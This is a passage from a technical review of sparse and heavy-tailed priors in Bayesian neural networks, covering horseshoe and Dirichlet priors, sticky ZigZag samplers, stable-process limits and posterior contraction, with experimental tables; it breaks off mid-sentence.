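They tested whether the horseshoe prior finds the right network size on a classification problem generated by a network with two hidden units. In its non-centred form, the horseshoe switched off all but two units, whether the network started with 15 or 100. The centred form struggled to recover this structure, and the Gaussian prior produced no sparsity, although all three models predicted well. On MNIST, the horseshoe networks had significantly lower error than networks with a Gaussian prior and about the same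 error as Blundell's two-Gaussian mixture, with many more units near zero. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since all three used fully factorised variational posteriors. All three did worse than a Gaussian-prior network with a more structured variational posterior, so the approximation mattered at least as much as the prior.

These units have tiny weights, not zero weights, so Ghosh and colleagues added an explicit pruning rule. With $\lambda$ as the unit's scale and $g$ as the layer's, the rule removes the unit when

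$$P(g\lambda<\delta\mid\mathcal D)>p_0,$$

with $p_0=0.9$ and $\delta=10^{-3}$ in most of their experiments. Their variational posterior makes $\log(g\lambda)$ Gaussian with some mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, so the condition is simply $m+1.28\,s<\log\delta$. For $s=1$, the median of $g\lambda$ must be below about 0.0003. The rule takes into account how uncertain the scale is, whereas a threshold on a point estimate doesn't.

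The user still has to pick $\delta$, and Ghosh and colleagues lowered it to $10^{-5}$ for their largest dataset. The rule also depends on how the posterior is approximated. With fully factorised posteriors, the scales separated useful units from useless ones but didn't shrink towards zero. Their structured approximation gave much stronger shrinkage with similar accuracy. In networks of 500 units, ten times the usual size for these regression benchmarks, pruning removed a large part of the excess, and retraining the remaining weight means made no significant difference.

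*Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Christos Louizos, Karen Ullrich and Max Welling, 2017) also puts shared scales on groups of weights and removes whole units, using a threshold on a point summary of the posterior. It then uses the posterior's uncertainty to store the remaining weights with fewer bits. For example, if a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1 and each has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, rounding them to the nearest 0.1 loses little. That leaves 21 possible values, which fit in 5 bits instead of the usual 32. Removing a unit also saves computation on ordinary hardware because it shrinks the weight matrix, while scattered zeros need special storage formats to bring a similar benefit.

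### The Dirichlet scale mixture prior

A scale shared by a unit shrinks all its incoming weights together, even if the unit needs only two of its inputs. The Dirichlet scale mixture prior of Arnstad and colleagues adds a level below the unit. For the weight from input $k$ to unit $j$,

$$w_{jk}\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\;g^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}\big),\qquad(\xi_{j1},\dots,\xi_{jp})\sim\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha),\qquad\sum_{k=1}^p\xi_{jk}=1.$$

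The Dirichlet distribution divides the unit's total prior variance $g^2\lambda_j^2$ among its $p$ inputs. For large $\alpha$ the shares are nearly equal and the prior reduces to one scale per unit. Their code uses $\alpha=0.1$, which makes the shares very uneven. With ten inputs, about half of them each receive less than a thousandth of the total. The density of a weight then grows like $|w|^{2\alpha-1}=|w|^{-0.8}$ near zero, a much sharper spike than the horseshoe's, which grows only logarithmically.

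The global scale $g$ is half-Cauchy. The Dirichlet horseshoe also gives $\lambda_j$ a half-Cauchy distribution, while the Dirichlet Student-t gives it a half-Student-t distribution with $\nu=3$. The Student-t here describes a unit's scale, not an individual weight. Both versions borrow a cap on large variances from the regularised horseshoe. Without the cap, the density of the shrinkage factor $\kappa$ near zero behaves like $\kappa^{\nu/2-1}$. At $\kappa=0$ this density is infinite for the horseshoe ($\nu=1$) and zero for the Student-t ($\nu=3$), so the Student-t version seldom leaves a weight entirely unshrunk.

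Heavy tails also weaken competition between inputs. The shares $\xi_{jk}$ are negatively correlated, but two variances $\lambda_j^2\xi_{jk}$ in the same unit are negatively correlated only if the squared coefficient of variation of $\lambda_j^2$ is below $1/(p\alpha)$. A heavy-tailed $\lambda_j$ increases this coefficient and can make the correlation positive.

Arnstad and colleagues compared the two versions with a Gaussian and a regularised horseshoe prior in networks with one hidden layer of 16 tanh units. They placed the sparse priors only on the first layer's weights and sampled with NUTS, using four chains of 1,000 draws after 1,000 warm-up steps. One task was the Friedman function, a synthetic regression in which five of ten inputs matter, and the inputs were either independent or correlated. Another was predicting the number of rings in an abalone's shell, a proxy for age, from eight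 strongly correlated features.

They pruned in two ways. The per-sample scheme deletes the smallest weights of each sampled network and averages the predictions of the pruned networks, so different samples can keep different weights. The posterior scheme averages each weight's absolute value over all samples and uses these averages to build one mask for every sample. The posterior scheme gives a single interpretable structure but is harsher. The table shows the root mean squared test error before pruning, and the pruning level at which error on the abalone dataset starts to rise under the per-sample scheme.

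| Prior | Friedman, 100 examples, independent | Friedman, 100 examples, correlated | Abalone, 10% of data | Abalone, all data | Abalone error rises from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.92 | 1.99 | 40–50% pruned |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 1.95 | 40–50% pruned |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.36 | 1.85 | 2.48 | 1.97 | about 90% pruned |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 1.89 | 1.52 | 2.70 | 1.96 | about 80% pruned |

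All three sparse priors had lower error than the Gaussian when data were scarce, but the advantage almost disappeared with more data. With 500 Friedman examples and independent inputs, the error was 1.15 for the Gaussian and about 1.11 for the sparse priors, close to the noise level of 1. The priors differed more under pruning, and these differences persisted on the full abalone data. On that dataset, under the posterior scheme, the regularised horseshoe deteriorated quickly, while the Dirichlet horseshoe kept its accuracy over a much wider range of pruning levels. On the Friedman data with independent inputs, the three sparse priors tolerated pruning about equally well and the Gaussian did much worse. With correlated inputs, the Dirichlet horseshoe tolerated pruning best, followed by the Dirichlet Student-t and then the regularised horseshoe.

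The Dirichlet Student-t had the lowest error on the small Friedman sets, so the prior that predicts best is not always the one that prunes best. The networks are also very small. The abalone network has 144 weights, so pruning 90% leaves about 14.

Arnstad and colleagues also replaced the Dirichlet shares with independent Beta variables that had the same marginal distribution. The predictions were nearly identical, except that the Dirichlet horseshoe did worse on the smallest Friedman datasets. The independent version used more effective parameters, so constraining the shares to sum to one mainly reduces the size of the model and does little for accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, the three sparse priors each classified 110 of 114 test cases correctly and the Gaussian 107, but the Gaussian had the lowest calibration error (0.027 against 0.029 to 0.032). These differences are too small to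 rank the priors on 114 cases.

The Dirichlet priors were also harder to sample. Divergent transitions are a sign that the sampler may have missed part of the posterior. With 100 Friedman examples, their number equalled 59% of the draws in a chain for the Dirichlet horseshoe, 35% for the Dirichlet Student-t, and less than 1% for the other two priors. Smaller steps improved the diagnostics without appreciably changing the predictions, so the accuracy figures are probably sound, but the weight posteriors are less certain.

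The paper's abstract also connects these priors to the cold posterior effect, in which artificially sharpened posteriors give better predictions. Arnstad and colleagues only cite earlier work for this connection and do not vary the posterior's temperature in their experiments, so their study provides no evidence that Dirichlet priors reduce the effect.

### Sampling exact zeros with sticky processes

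The same group then removed the need for a threshold. Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, sample the spike-and-slab posterior directly. Their main sampler builds on the ZigZag process, which moves every weight in a straight line at speed 1 and occasionally reverses one of them. With $v_i=\pm1$ as the direction of weight $i$ and $U$ as the negative log posterior, weight $i$ reverses at the rate

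$$\max\Big(0,\;v_i\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_i}\Big).$$

A weight never turns round while it moves towards higher posterior density, and it becomes more likely to turn the faster the density falls. The sticky version adds one rule. When a weight reaches zero it stops, waits for a random time with an exponential distribution of rate

$$\kappa_i=\frac{\rho\,p_{\text{slab}}(0)}{1-\rho},$$

and then continues in the same direction. The share of time that a weight spends frozen estimates the posterior probability that it is zero.

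The weight on an always-black pixel shows why this rate is right. The data don't affect this weight, so it should be nonzero a fraction $\rho$ of the time. While moving, it crosses zero on average once every $1/p_{\text{slab}}(0)$ units of time, and after each crossing it stays at zero for $(1-\rho)/(\rho\,p_{\text{slab}}(0))$ on average. The fraction of time it spends moving is therefore exactly $\rho$. In their fully connected MNIST network, with $\rho=0.05$ and a slab standard deviation of $2/28$, such a weight moves for about 0.18 time units on average and then stays at zero for about 3.4.

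Arnstad and colleagues use a Gaussian slab, so the zeros don't come from heavy tails. They didn't try Laplace or Student-t slabs, but the formula would also apply to those because it needs only a finite slab density at zero.

Simulating the reversals exactly requires an upper bound on the reversal rate. They build one numerically over short windows, and it holds as long as the rate doesn't switch between concave and convex within a window. They can detect a violation of the bound only when the sampler proposes a reversal, and they found none in their regression runs. The table gives Boston Housing results averaged over five train/test splits, with standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3.

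| Method | Zeros, 50 units | Error, 50 units | Zeros, 3 layers of 50 | Error, 3 layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS, Gaussian prior | none | 2.86 | none | 2.73 |
| ZigZag, Gaussian prior | none | 2.88 | none | 2.78 |
| Sticky ZigZag, ρ = 0.3 | 67% | 2.97 | 69% | 2.90 |
| Sticky ZigZag, ρ = 0.1 | 86% | 3.07 | 89% | 2.99 |
| Hubin–Storvik variational method, ρ = 0.3 | 86% | 3.27 | 88% | 3.62 |

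Setting almost nine in ten weights to zero raised the error by 7% to 10% relative to NUTS, which is about the size of the standard errors. The variational method had a similar number of zeros but a clearly higher error, so sampling the posterior helped here. Results on three other regression datasets were similar. The sparse model can even have a lower error than NUTS when the true function is simple. On a one-dimensional curve that is nearly flat apart from one sharp bump, the sticky sampler with 87% zeros had an error of 0.109, compared with 0.115 for NUTS and a noise level of 0.1.

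The user largely decides how sparse the network becomes by choosing $\rho$, the expected share of nonzero weights under the prior. On the Boston dataset, the share of zero weights stayed close to $1-\rho$ as $\rho$ varied from 0.01 to 0.9. On some datasets, though, the small network kept many more weights than the prior implied. At $\rho=0.1$, for example, only 62% of its weights were zero on data about the energy efficiency of buildings, rather than about 90%.

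For MNIST they trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and compared five versions on 8,000 test images.

| Version | Zeros | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | none | 98.4% | 0.085 | 0.012 |
| MAP estimate | none | 98.1% | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| Pruned MAP estimate | 91% | 98.2% | 0.059 | 0.007 |
| ZigZag, Gaussian prior | none | 97.6% | 0.081 | 0.007 |
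| Sticky ZigZag, ρ = 0.05 | 98% | 98.0% | 0.076 | 0.016 |

The sticky sampler keeps about 5,400 of 268,800 weights and beats the dense sampler on accuracy and NLL. But it starts from the pruned MAP estimate, a single network refitted after its small weights were deleted, and that network does better than the sticky sampler on all three measures. These are single runs with minibatches, which bias the sampler, and Arnstad and colleagues don't expect the runs to have converged.

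The black pixels do affect predictions when the test images are noisy. Under the Gaussian prior, every black-pixel weight keeps its full prior variance, so noise in those pixels disturbs the predictions. In the sticky samples, only 5% of these weights are nonzero, and the network is clearly more robust to added noise than the dense one, though less robust than the SGD and MAP networks. In a convolutional network, whose filters apply to all positions in the image, the two samplers produce about equally robust networks.

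Computation is the main obstacle. On the Boston data, the dense ZigZag sampler produced about 20 times fewer effective samples per gradient than NUTS in the small network and 50 times fewer in the larger one. The MNIST runs took about 16 hours each on one GPU.

### Finding weak signals

Sparsity can also help identify which inputs matter, especially in fields such as genetics, where there are many inputs and each explains very little. Experts in such fields often know roughly how many inputs are relevant and how much of the outcome the inputs can explain, and Cui and colleagues use both.

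A standard spike-and-slab prior on the inputs is too rigid for the first kind. With 1,000 inputs and an inclusion probability of 5%, the number $m$ of relevant inputs is 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, which is far more certainty than most experts have. If an expert can give only a range from $m_-$ to $m_+$, Cui and colleagues instead use

$$p(m)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{c}{2}\max\{m-m_+,\;m_--m,\;0\}\Big),$$

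which is flat inside the range and falls off exponentially outside it, at a speed set by $c$. It also makes the inputs depend on one another. Under the standard prior, finding one relevant input says nothing about the others. Under this one, once the network has included about $m_+$ inputs, each further one carries a penalty, so strong true signals help to exclude false ones. In the extreme case of an expert who is certain that $m=5$, five confirmed inputs rule out all the rest.

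The second kind of knowledge concerns the proportion of variance explained,

$$\text{PVE}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

where $f$ is the network's output. A prior on the weights implies a distribution for this quantity. If typical functions under the prior have variance 9 and the noise has variance 1, the prior expects the inputs to explain 90% of the outcome, whereas a single gene may explain only 1% of a trait. Cui and colleagues first fix the zero-or-one inclusion variables to match the expected number of inputs. They then adjust the distribution of the continuous local scales by gradient descent until the implied distribution of the PVE matches the expert's.

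In experiments on several public datasets and a genetics problem with weak, sparse signals, this prior predicted better than existing neural network priors. It also often predicted better than when its parameters were chosen by cross-validation, which takes much more computation.

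## What functions do networks with heavy-tailed weights represent?

A prior on weights is also a prior on functions, because each draw of the weights defines one function. In a very wide network, heavy tails change the typical function only if the weights have infinite variance or share a random scale. Independent Laplace weights have finite variance and no shared random scale, so a wide enough network with Laplace weights behaves almost exactly like one with Gaussian weights.

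### The Gaussian process limit

The argument goes back to Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*. Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, where unit $j$ has input weights $u_j$, a bias $a_j$ and an output weight $v_j$:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\,\phi(u_j^\top x+a_j).$$

Fix any $k$ inputs and look at the $k$ outputs together. Each unit adds one random vector to them. These vectors are independent, have the same distribution, and have mean zero because $v_j$ does. If $v_j$ has a finite variance $\sigma^2$ and $\phi$ is bounded, their covariance is finite too. The central limit theorem then makes the $k$ outputs jointly Gaussian as $n$ grows, with covariance

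$$K(x,x')=\sigma^2\,E\big[\phi(u^\top x+a)\,\phi(u^\top x'+a)\big].$$

A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process, and $K$ is its kernel.

The kernel $K$ depends on the output weights only through $\sigma^2$, so Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t ($\nu>2$) output weights lead to the same limit if their variances are equal. In a deep network, the same argument applies to every layer except the first. The number of inputs stays fixed, so the shape of the first layer's weight distribution does not average out and can still affect the kernel.

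Two very wide networks, one with Laplace weights and one with Gaussian weights, also make nearly the same predictions after training on the same data, if both posteriors are exact. This follows from *Posterior Bayesian neural networks with dependent weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025), which proves that if the outputs converge under the prior as width grows, they also converge under the posterior, provided the likelihood is a bounded continuous function of them. A Gaussian noise model satisfies this condition.

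The remaining effect occurs only at finite width. With $n$ ReLU units and Gaussian input weights, the kurtosis of the output at a single input is $3+15/n$ for Gaussian output weights and $3+33/n$ for Laplace ones, or 3.15 and 3.33 at 100 units. For Student-t output weights with $\nu=3$, the kurtosis is infinite at every width, but the probability of an extreme output still falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

The effect is easier to see in the share of the output's variance that comes from a single unit. Suppose every hidden unit outputs $-1$ or $1$, so that each unit's share is proportional to its squared output weight. The table gives the typical share of the unit with the largest squared weight. For the finite-variance priors, this is the median of the largest squared weight divided by the expected sum of squared weights. For the Cauchy, it is the average share in the limit.

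| Output weights | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 7% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Laplace | 12% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| Cauchy (Student-t, ν = 1) | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Networks with Student-t weights at $\nu=3$ approach the Gaussian limit so slowly that the difference can matter at practical widths, and networks with Cauchy weights never approach it.

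### Infinite variance

When $\nu$ is below 2, the output weights have no finite variance and the central limit theorem no longer applies. A more general theorem replaces the Gaussian with a symmetric α-stable distribution, which has no simple density in most cases but a simple characteristic function:

$$E\big[e^{itX}\big]=e^{-|\sigma t|^\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha\le2.$$

A symmetric α-stable distribution with scale $\sigma$ has characteristic function $e^{-|\sigma t|^\alpha}$, where $0<\alpha\le 2$. It is Gaussian at $\alpha=2$ and Cauchy at $\alpha=1$, and for $\alpha<2$ its tail probability falls like $x^{-\alpha}$. Raising the characteristic function to the power $n$ shows that a sum of $n$ independent copies has the same distribution as one copy multiplied by $n^{1/\alpha}$. A network with $n$ hidden units therefore has to divide its sum by $n^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $\sqrt n$, and its limit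 as $n$ grows is an α-stable process.

The largest of $n$ such weights is itself of order $n^{1/\alpha}$, as large as the whole sum, so a few units dominate however wide the network is. One can write the limit as a series,

$$f(x)=C\sum_{k\ge1}\varepsilon_k\,\Gamma_k^{-1/\alpha}\,\phi_k(x),$$

where the $\varepsilon_k$ are random signs, the $\phi_k$ are independent random hidden units, and $\Gamma_k$ is the time of the $k$-th event in a random process that averages one event per unit of time. Since $\Gamma_k$ is roughly $k$, the output weights in the Cauchy case fall off roughly like $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13$ and so on. *Universality in randomly connected neural networks* (2026) uses a series of this form for random recurrent networks, where a few large weights likewise carry each neuron's input.

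A unit that outputs $\pm1$ changes sign across a line (or a hyperplane, with more than two inputs), and the network's output jumps there in proportion to the unit's output weight $v_j$. In the Gaussian limit every jump shrinks to zero and the function is continuous, but in the stable limit some jumps do not shrink to zero.

Der and Lee (2005), in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, proved convergence for one hidden layer. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, extended it to deep networks whose layers all widen together. Their proof uses the fact that a weighted sum of stable variables is stable. Given the $n$ values $f_j$ in the previous layer, the input to a unit is α-stable with scale $\sigma_n$, where

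$$\sigma_n^\alpha=\sigma_b^\alpha+\frac{\sigma_w^\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\phi(f_j)|^\alpha\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma_b^\alpha+\sigma_w^\alpha\,E|\phi(f)|^\alpha .$$

Here $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ are the scales of the weights and biases. Averaging removes the randomness of the previous layer, so one can compute each layer's scale from the scale of the layer below. The expectation must be finite, but with ReLU it is not, because $E|f|^\alpha$ is infinite for an α-stable $f$, so ReLU networks need a different scaling.

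Favaro and colleagues assumed exactly stable weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *α-stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks*, needed only the right tails, so their theorem covers Student-t priors at every $\nu$, for bounded activations:

- For $\nu>2$ the limit is Gaussian with the usual $\sqrt n$ scaling.
- At $\nu=2$ the variance is infinite but the limit is still Gaussian, with a scaling of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$.
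- For $\nu<2$ the limit is α-stable with $\alpha=\nu$.

The theorem also allows different tails in different layers. It is less clear how fast the networks converge. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) surveys several bounds for the Gaussian limit but cites only one earlier result for α-stable weights.

*Wide stable neural networks* (Soto, 2024) extends the convergence result from finite sets of outputs to whole functions. It also shows that with one input, a Lipschitz activation such as tanh and $\alpha>1$, the limiting functions are continuous, so apparent jumps in plots are very steep rises. Based on simulations, Soto considers continuity unlikely in the Cauchy case.

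### Computing the posterior of the stable limit

Prediction with a Gaussian process takes only linear algebra on the kernel matrix, but a stable process has no covariance from which to build that matrix. Neal simulated networks with stable-process limits and saw large jumps, but he knew of no simple way to characterise these processes. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (Loría and Bhadra, 2023) gives a method for posterior inference in networks with one hidden layer of $\pm1$ units, Gaussian input weights and α-stable output weights.

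Each hidden unit splits the $n$ training inputs into those on its positive side and those on its negative side. When the inputs have few dimensions, only a limited number of splits are possible. For example, with forty points on a line, a unit can switch sign in one of the 39 gaps between them or not at all. Units that make the same split can be merged into one, because a sum of stable weights is again stable. Let $\tau_\ell$ be the vector of $\pm1$ values for split $\ell$ and $q_\ell$ the probability that a random unit makes that split.

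The merged output weight is α-stable, and a symmetric α-stable variable is yet another scale mixture of Gaussians. Its random variance $s_\ell$ has a positive stable distribution with index $\alpha/2$. Given these variances, the observations $y$ are jointly Gaussian:

$$y\mid s\sim\mathcal N(0,Q_s),\qquad Q_s=c\sum_\ell s_\ell\,q_\ell^{2/\alpha}\,\tau_\ell\tau_\ell^\top+\sigma^2I,$$

where $c$ sets the overall scale and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. An MCMC sampler draws the $s_\ell$ and the noise variance, and ordinary Gaussian process formulas give the predictions for each draw. At $\alpha=2$ every $s_\ell$ equals 1, so the kernel is fixed in advance and data cannot change it. Below 2 the data favour some splits over others, and the kernel adapts.

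Loría and Bhadra tested this on a step function with three jumps, observed at 40 points with noise. Their method, with $\alpha=1.1$ chosen by cross-validation, had a smaller prediction error than two Gaussian process methods and a Gaussian-prior BNN with 100 hidden units, all of which smoothed over the jumps. On continuous functions, their method did about as well as the others. On house prices in Taipei, with location as the input, its mean absolute error was 0.415, against 0.402 for the better Gaussian process method and 0.501 for the BNN, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07. The advantage therefore seems specific to functions with jumps. The number of splits grows like $n^I$ for $n$ observations and $I$ inputs, which limits the method to two or three inputs.

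### Scales that survive the limit

Independent weights of finite variance lose their shape in the limit because averaging removes it. Averaging cannot remove a random variance that many weights share. If all the output weights have one common variance $\tau$, then

$$f(x)=\sqrt\tau\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j\,\phi(u_j^\top x+a_j)\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt\tau\,g(x),$$

with $\beta_j$ standard Gaussian and $g$ a Gaussian process. The limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different overall scales. If $\tau$ is inverse-gamma, any finite set of outputs has a multivariate Student-t distribution, and $f$ is a Student-t process.

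Apollonio and colleagues cite a proof that the posterior also converges to a Student-t process if the noise variance contains the same $\tau$. The consequences are modest. Let $K$ be the covariance matrix of $n$ observations $y$ at $\tau=1$, noise included. The mean prediction is the same as the Gaussian process's, and the squared scale of the predictive distribution is the Gaussian process's variance times

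$$\frac{\nu s^2+y^\top K^{-1}y}{\nu+n}.$$

With 50 observations, the quadratic form $y^\top K^{-1}y$ averages 50 if the assumed scale is right. If it is 200, with $\nu=3$ and $s=1$, the factor is 3.8, which makes the prediction intervals about twice as wide. A Student-t process corrects a wrong overall scale, but its functions are as smooth as those of the underlying Gaussian process. Student-t processes can also arise from Gaussian weights. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) derives them for a network with one hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

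*Deep kernel posterior learning under infinite variance prior weights* (Loría and Bhadra, 2024) uses shared scales to avoid counting splits. All the outgoing weights of a hidden layer share one variance, drawn from a positive stable distribution, and each input has its own variance. Given these few variances, the deep network is a Gaussian process whose kernel is computed recursively over the layers. The table shows root mean squared errors on functions with jumps.

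| Method | 1 input | 2 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stable weights (2023 method) | 0.52 | 0.57 | not feasible |
| Shared stable scales | 0.57 | 0.86 | 8.08 |
| Gaussian process, Bayesian | 0.69 | 0.90 | 10.39 |
| Gaussian process, maximum likelihood | 0.77 | 1.19 | 8.32 |

With ReLU units, each draw from the shared-scale model is a draw from a Gaussian process with a continuous kernel, so it cannot contain a true jump. This probably explains why the model does so much worse than the one with independent weights when there are two inputs. The shared-scale model's separate scale for each input is useful on other problems. The model had the lowest error on two of three standard regression datasets (0.31 against 0.48 for the best Gaussian process on yacht data) and was practically tied on the third. Networks with up to 16 layers did no better than shallow ones on the jump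 functions.

A third arrangement gives each hidden unit its own variance, shared by all the unit's outgoing weights. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022) derives the limit for a broad class of such priors. The kernel becomes, up to constants,

$$K(x,x')=a\,E\big[\phi(x)\phi(x')\big]+\sum_j T_j\,\phi_j(x)\,\phi_j(x').$$

The constant $a$ is the combined variance of the many units whose individual variances become negligible, and the $T_j$ are the random variances of the units that stay important. If no units stay important, the limit is the ordinary Gaussian process.

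The horseshoe prior gives an example of the $T_j$. Suppose unit $j$ has variance $\lambda_j^2/n^2$, with $\lambda_j$ half-Cauchy. The expected number of units with variance above $t$ is $n\,P(\lambda_j>n\sqrt t)$, which tends to $0.64/\sqrt t$. An infinitely wide layer therefore has on average 0.64 units with variance above 1, 6.4 above 0.01, and 64 above 0.0001, while $a$ is zero. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, this is the α-stable limit at $\alpha=1$, because each unit has a single outgoing weight. With several outputs, the two limits differ. When each unit's outgoing weights share one variance, the same few units contribute most to all ten class scores of a digit classifier. Independent weights, including stable ones, make the outputs independent in the limit, so the ten scores would share no features.

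Apollonio and colleagues worked out the posterior for this model in 2025. With a Gaussian likelihood the limit is again a mixture. Each possible kernel $K$ makes its usual Gaussian process predictions, and the posterior weights it by how probable the data are under it:

$$p(K\mid y)\propto p(y\mid K)\,p(K).$$

Their formula requires $K$ to be invertible. A kernel built from $m$ units has rank at most $m$ ($m+1$ with a bias), so if $a$ is zero, infinitely many units must keep some variance, as they do under the horseshoe. They also showed that the order in which the layers become wide doesn't matter if the activation is continuous and bounded, but their theorem widens one layer at a time, unlike that of Favaro and colleagues.

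### Tails that grow with depth

Gaussian weights don't imply Gaussian hidden units. Mariia Vladimirova and co-authors proved in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* that with ReLU-like activations, which grow linearly in at least one direction, the units have heavier tails the deeper they lie. For a unit $U$ in layer $\ell$, the tail probability falls roughly like

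$$P(|U|\ge x)\approx\exp\big(-c\,x^{2/\ell}\big).$$

With Gaussian weights, the prior on first-layer units is Gaussian, the prior on second-layer units has exponential tails like the Laplace, and the tails in the third layer fall like $\exp(-c\,x^{2/3})$, more slowly than any exponential. All moments remain finite, so the tails never become power laws.

With Gaussian weights, units in deeper layers have heavier tails because they contain products of more weights. For a Gaussian variable, $E[|X|^k]^{1/k}$ grows like $\sqrt k$. Each layer multiplies by another independent Gaussian weight, which contributes another factor of $\sqrt k$, so the growth at layer $\ell$ is $k^{\ell/2}$. The proof shows that summing over many units doesn't weaken this growth, because powers of units in the same layer never have negative covariance. Batch normalisation leaves the tail exponent unchanged. A bounded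 activation such as tanh removes the effect because it bounds the units.

This is consistent with the Gaussian process limit. The exponent is the same at every width, but in a wide network the heavy tail starts further out and carries less probability. For example, the output kurtosis under Gaussian weights is $3+15/n$, and all of the excess over 3 comes from the random hidden units. In narrow, deep ReLU networks, a Gaussian prior on the weights is already a heavy-tailed prior on functions, so a Laplace prior adds less.

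### Recovering functions with jumps

Priors that allow jumps are useful in inverse problems, where one reconstructs an unknown function from indirect, noisy measurements. A smooth prior blurs the edges in photographs and the shock fronts in solutions of some fluid equations.

A single tanh unit shows why heavy tails help. The function $a\tanh(w(x-\xi))$ moves from $-a$ to $a$ around the point $\xi$, over a distance of roughly $2/|w|$ on each side. A sharp edge needs a large $w$, which is very unlikely under a Gaussian prior, and a function with few edges needs few such weights. Soto's results give some theoretical support for using heavy tails this way, because the posterior for an inverse problem also converges to a well-defined limit as the network widens.

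Habscheid and Glaubitz noticed that the sharpest edges in earlier networks of this kind all lie near zero. A first-layer unit with incoming weight $w$ and bias $b$ has its edge at $\xi=-b/w$. If $b$ and $w$ are independent and $w$ is heavy-tailed, the largest weights make the sharpest edges and also place them near zero. To avoid this, their networks give a unit's incoming weights a random variance $\psi$ and its bias a variance of $c^2\psi$, so $\xi$ follows a Cauchy distribution with scale $c$ whatever the value of $\psi$. At $c=2$, the value they used, the density of edges is only 1.25 times as high at 0 as at $\pm1$, and about 30% of first-layer units have their edge between $-1$ and 1.

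For the experiments, they gave $\psi$ an inverse-gamma distribution that makes each weight Student-t with $\nu=2$. The results come from MAP ensembles, not full posteriors. Two of the tests compared ensembles of 50 networks, each with four hidden layers of 64 tanh units, against networks with a standard Gaussian prior and with a Cauchy prior of scale 0.1. One test was denoising a piecewise constant signal and the other was deblurring a piecewise smooth one, both from 50 measurements with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

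The table gives the error of the average prediction as a percentage of the signal's size. It also gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to a whole predictive distribution and is lower for better forecasts.

| Prior | Denoising error | Denoising CRPS | Deblurring error | Deblurring CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 12.8% | 0.061 | 19.7% | 0.104 |
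| Cauchy | 11.6% | 0.048 | 86.3% | 0.488 |
| Hierarchical Student-t | 11.1% | 0.038 | 14.8% | 0.069 |

The hierarchical prior did best on all four measures. In denoising, its average prediction was only slightly more accurate than the others, but its uncertainty estimates improved more. Nearly all members of the Cauchy ensemble had converged to the same solution, so their intervals were too narrow. The hierarchical ensemble's intervals were somewhat too wide, but their coverage was closer to correct. The Cauchy networks became more competitive when measurement noise was 0.05 or below.

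The networks' starting points affected the results as much as their priors did. For the figures above, the Gaussian and Cauchy networks started from the software's default initialisation, and the hierarchical networks started from draws from their prior. In denoising, the Cauchy networks' error rose to 149% when they started from prior draws, and the hierarchical networks' error rose to 19.2%, worse than the Gaussian networks', when they started from the default.

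The two priors also differ in scale. First-layer weights are typically about ten times as large under the hierarchical prior as under the standard Gaussian, and a Gaussian prior with a larger variance on these weights would also allow steep edges. Habscheid and Glaubitz found that their method's error was stable over wide ranges of this scale, but they didn't tune the Gaussian baseline. A fair test of the tails alone would give both priors the same scale.

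Their last test was a two-dimensional conservation law, an equation for how a quantity moves and forms shocks. The task was to recover a disc-shaped starting state from 484 noisy measurements taken at a later time. They trained ten networks with 128 units per layer and discarded one whose training had failed. The recovered starting state had an error of 21.1%, and running the equation forward from it gave a later state with an error of 7.8%. The errors and the disagreement between networks were concentrated along the edge of the disc. They did not test Gaussian or Cauchy networks on this problem.

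## What has been proved about posteriors with heavy-tailed weights?

Several theorems since 2023 show that, with a suitable scale, heavy-tailed weight priors let the posterior converge to an unknown function almost as fast as any method can, without a parameter for the function's smoothness. The theorems cover simple regression models and neural networks. Most of them concern a modified posterior that gives the data less influence, and none guarantees that a network's uncertainty estimates are correct.

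### Contraction and adaptation

The theorems assume that a fixed function $f_0$ generated the data and ask how quickly the posterior concentrates around it. The posterior contracts at rate $\varepsilon_n$ if, for some constant $M$ and averaging over datasets of size $n$,

$$E_{f_0}\,P\big(\|f-f_0\|\le M\varepsilon_n\mid\mathcal D\big)\to1.$$

The minimax rate is the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for every function in a class. For functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, $\beta$ derivatives), it is $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

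With one input, the rate comes from a short calculation. Write $f_0$ as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, where smoothness $\beta$ means that the $k$-th coefficient is at most about $k^{-\beta-1/2}$. Suppose the data give one measurement of each coefficient, with noise variance $1/n$. Keeping the first $K$ measurements and setting the rest to zero gives a squared error of about

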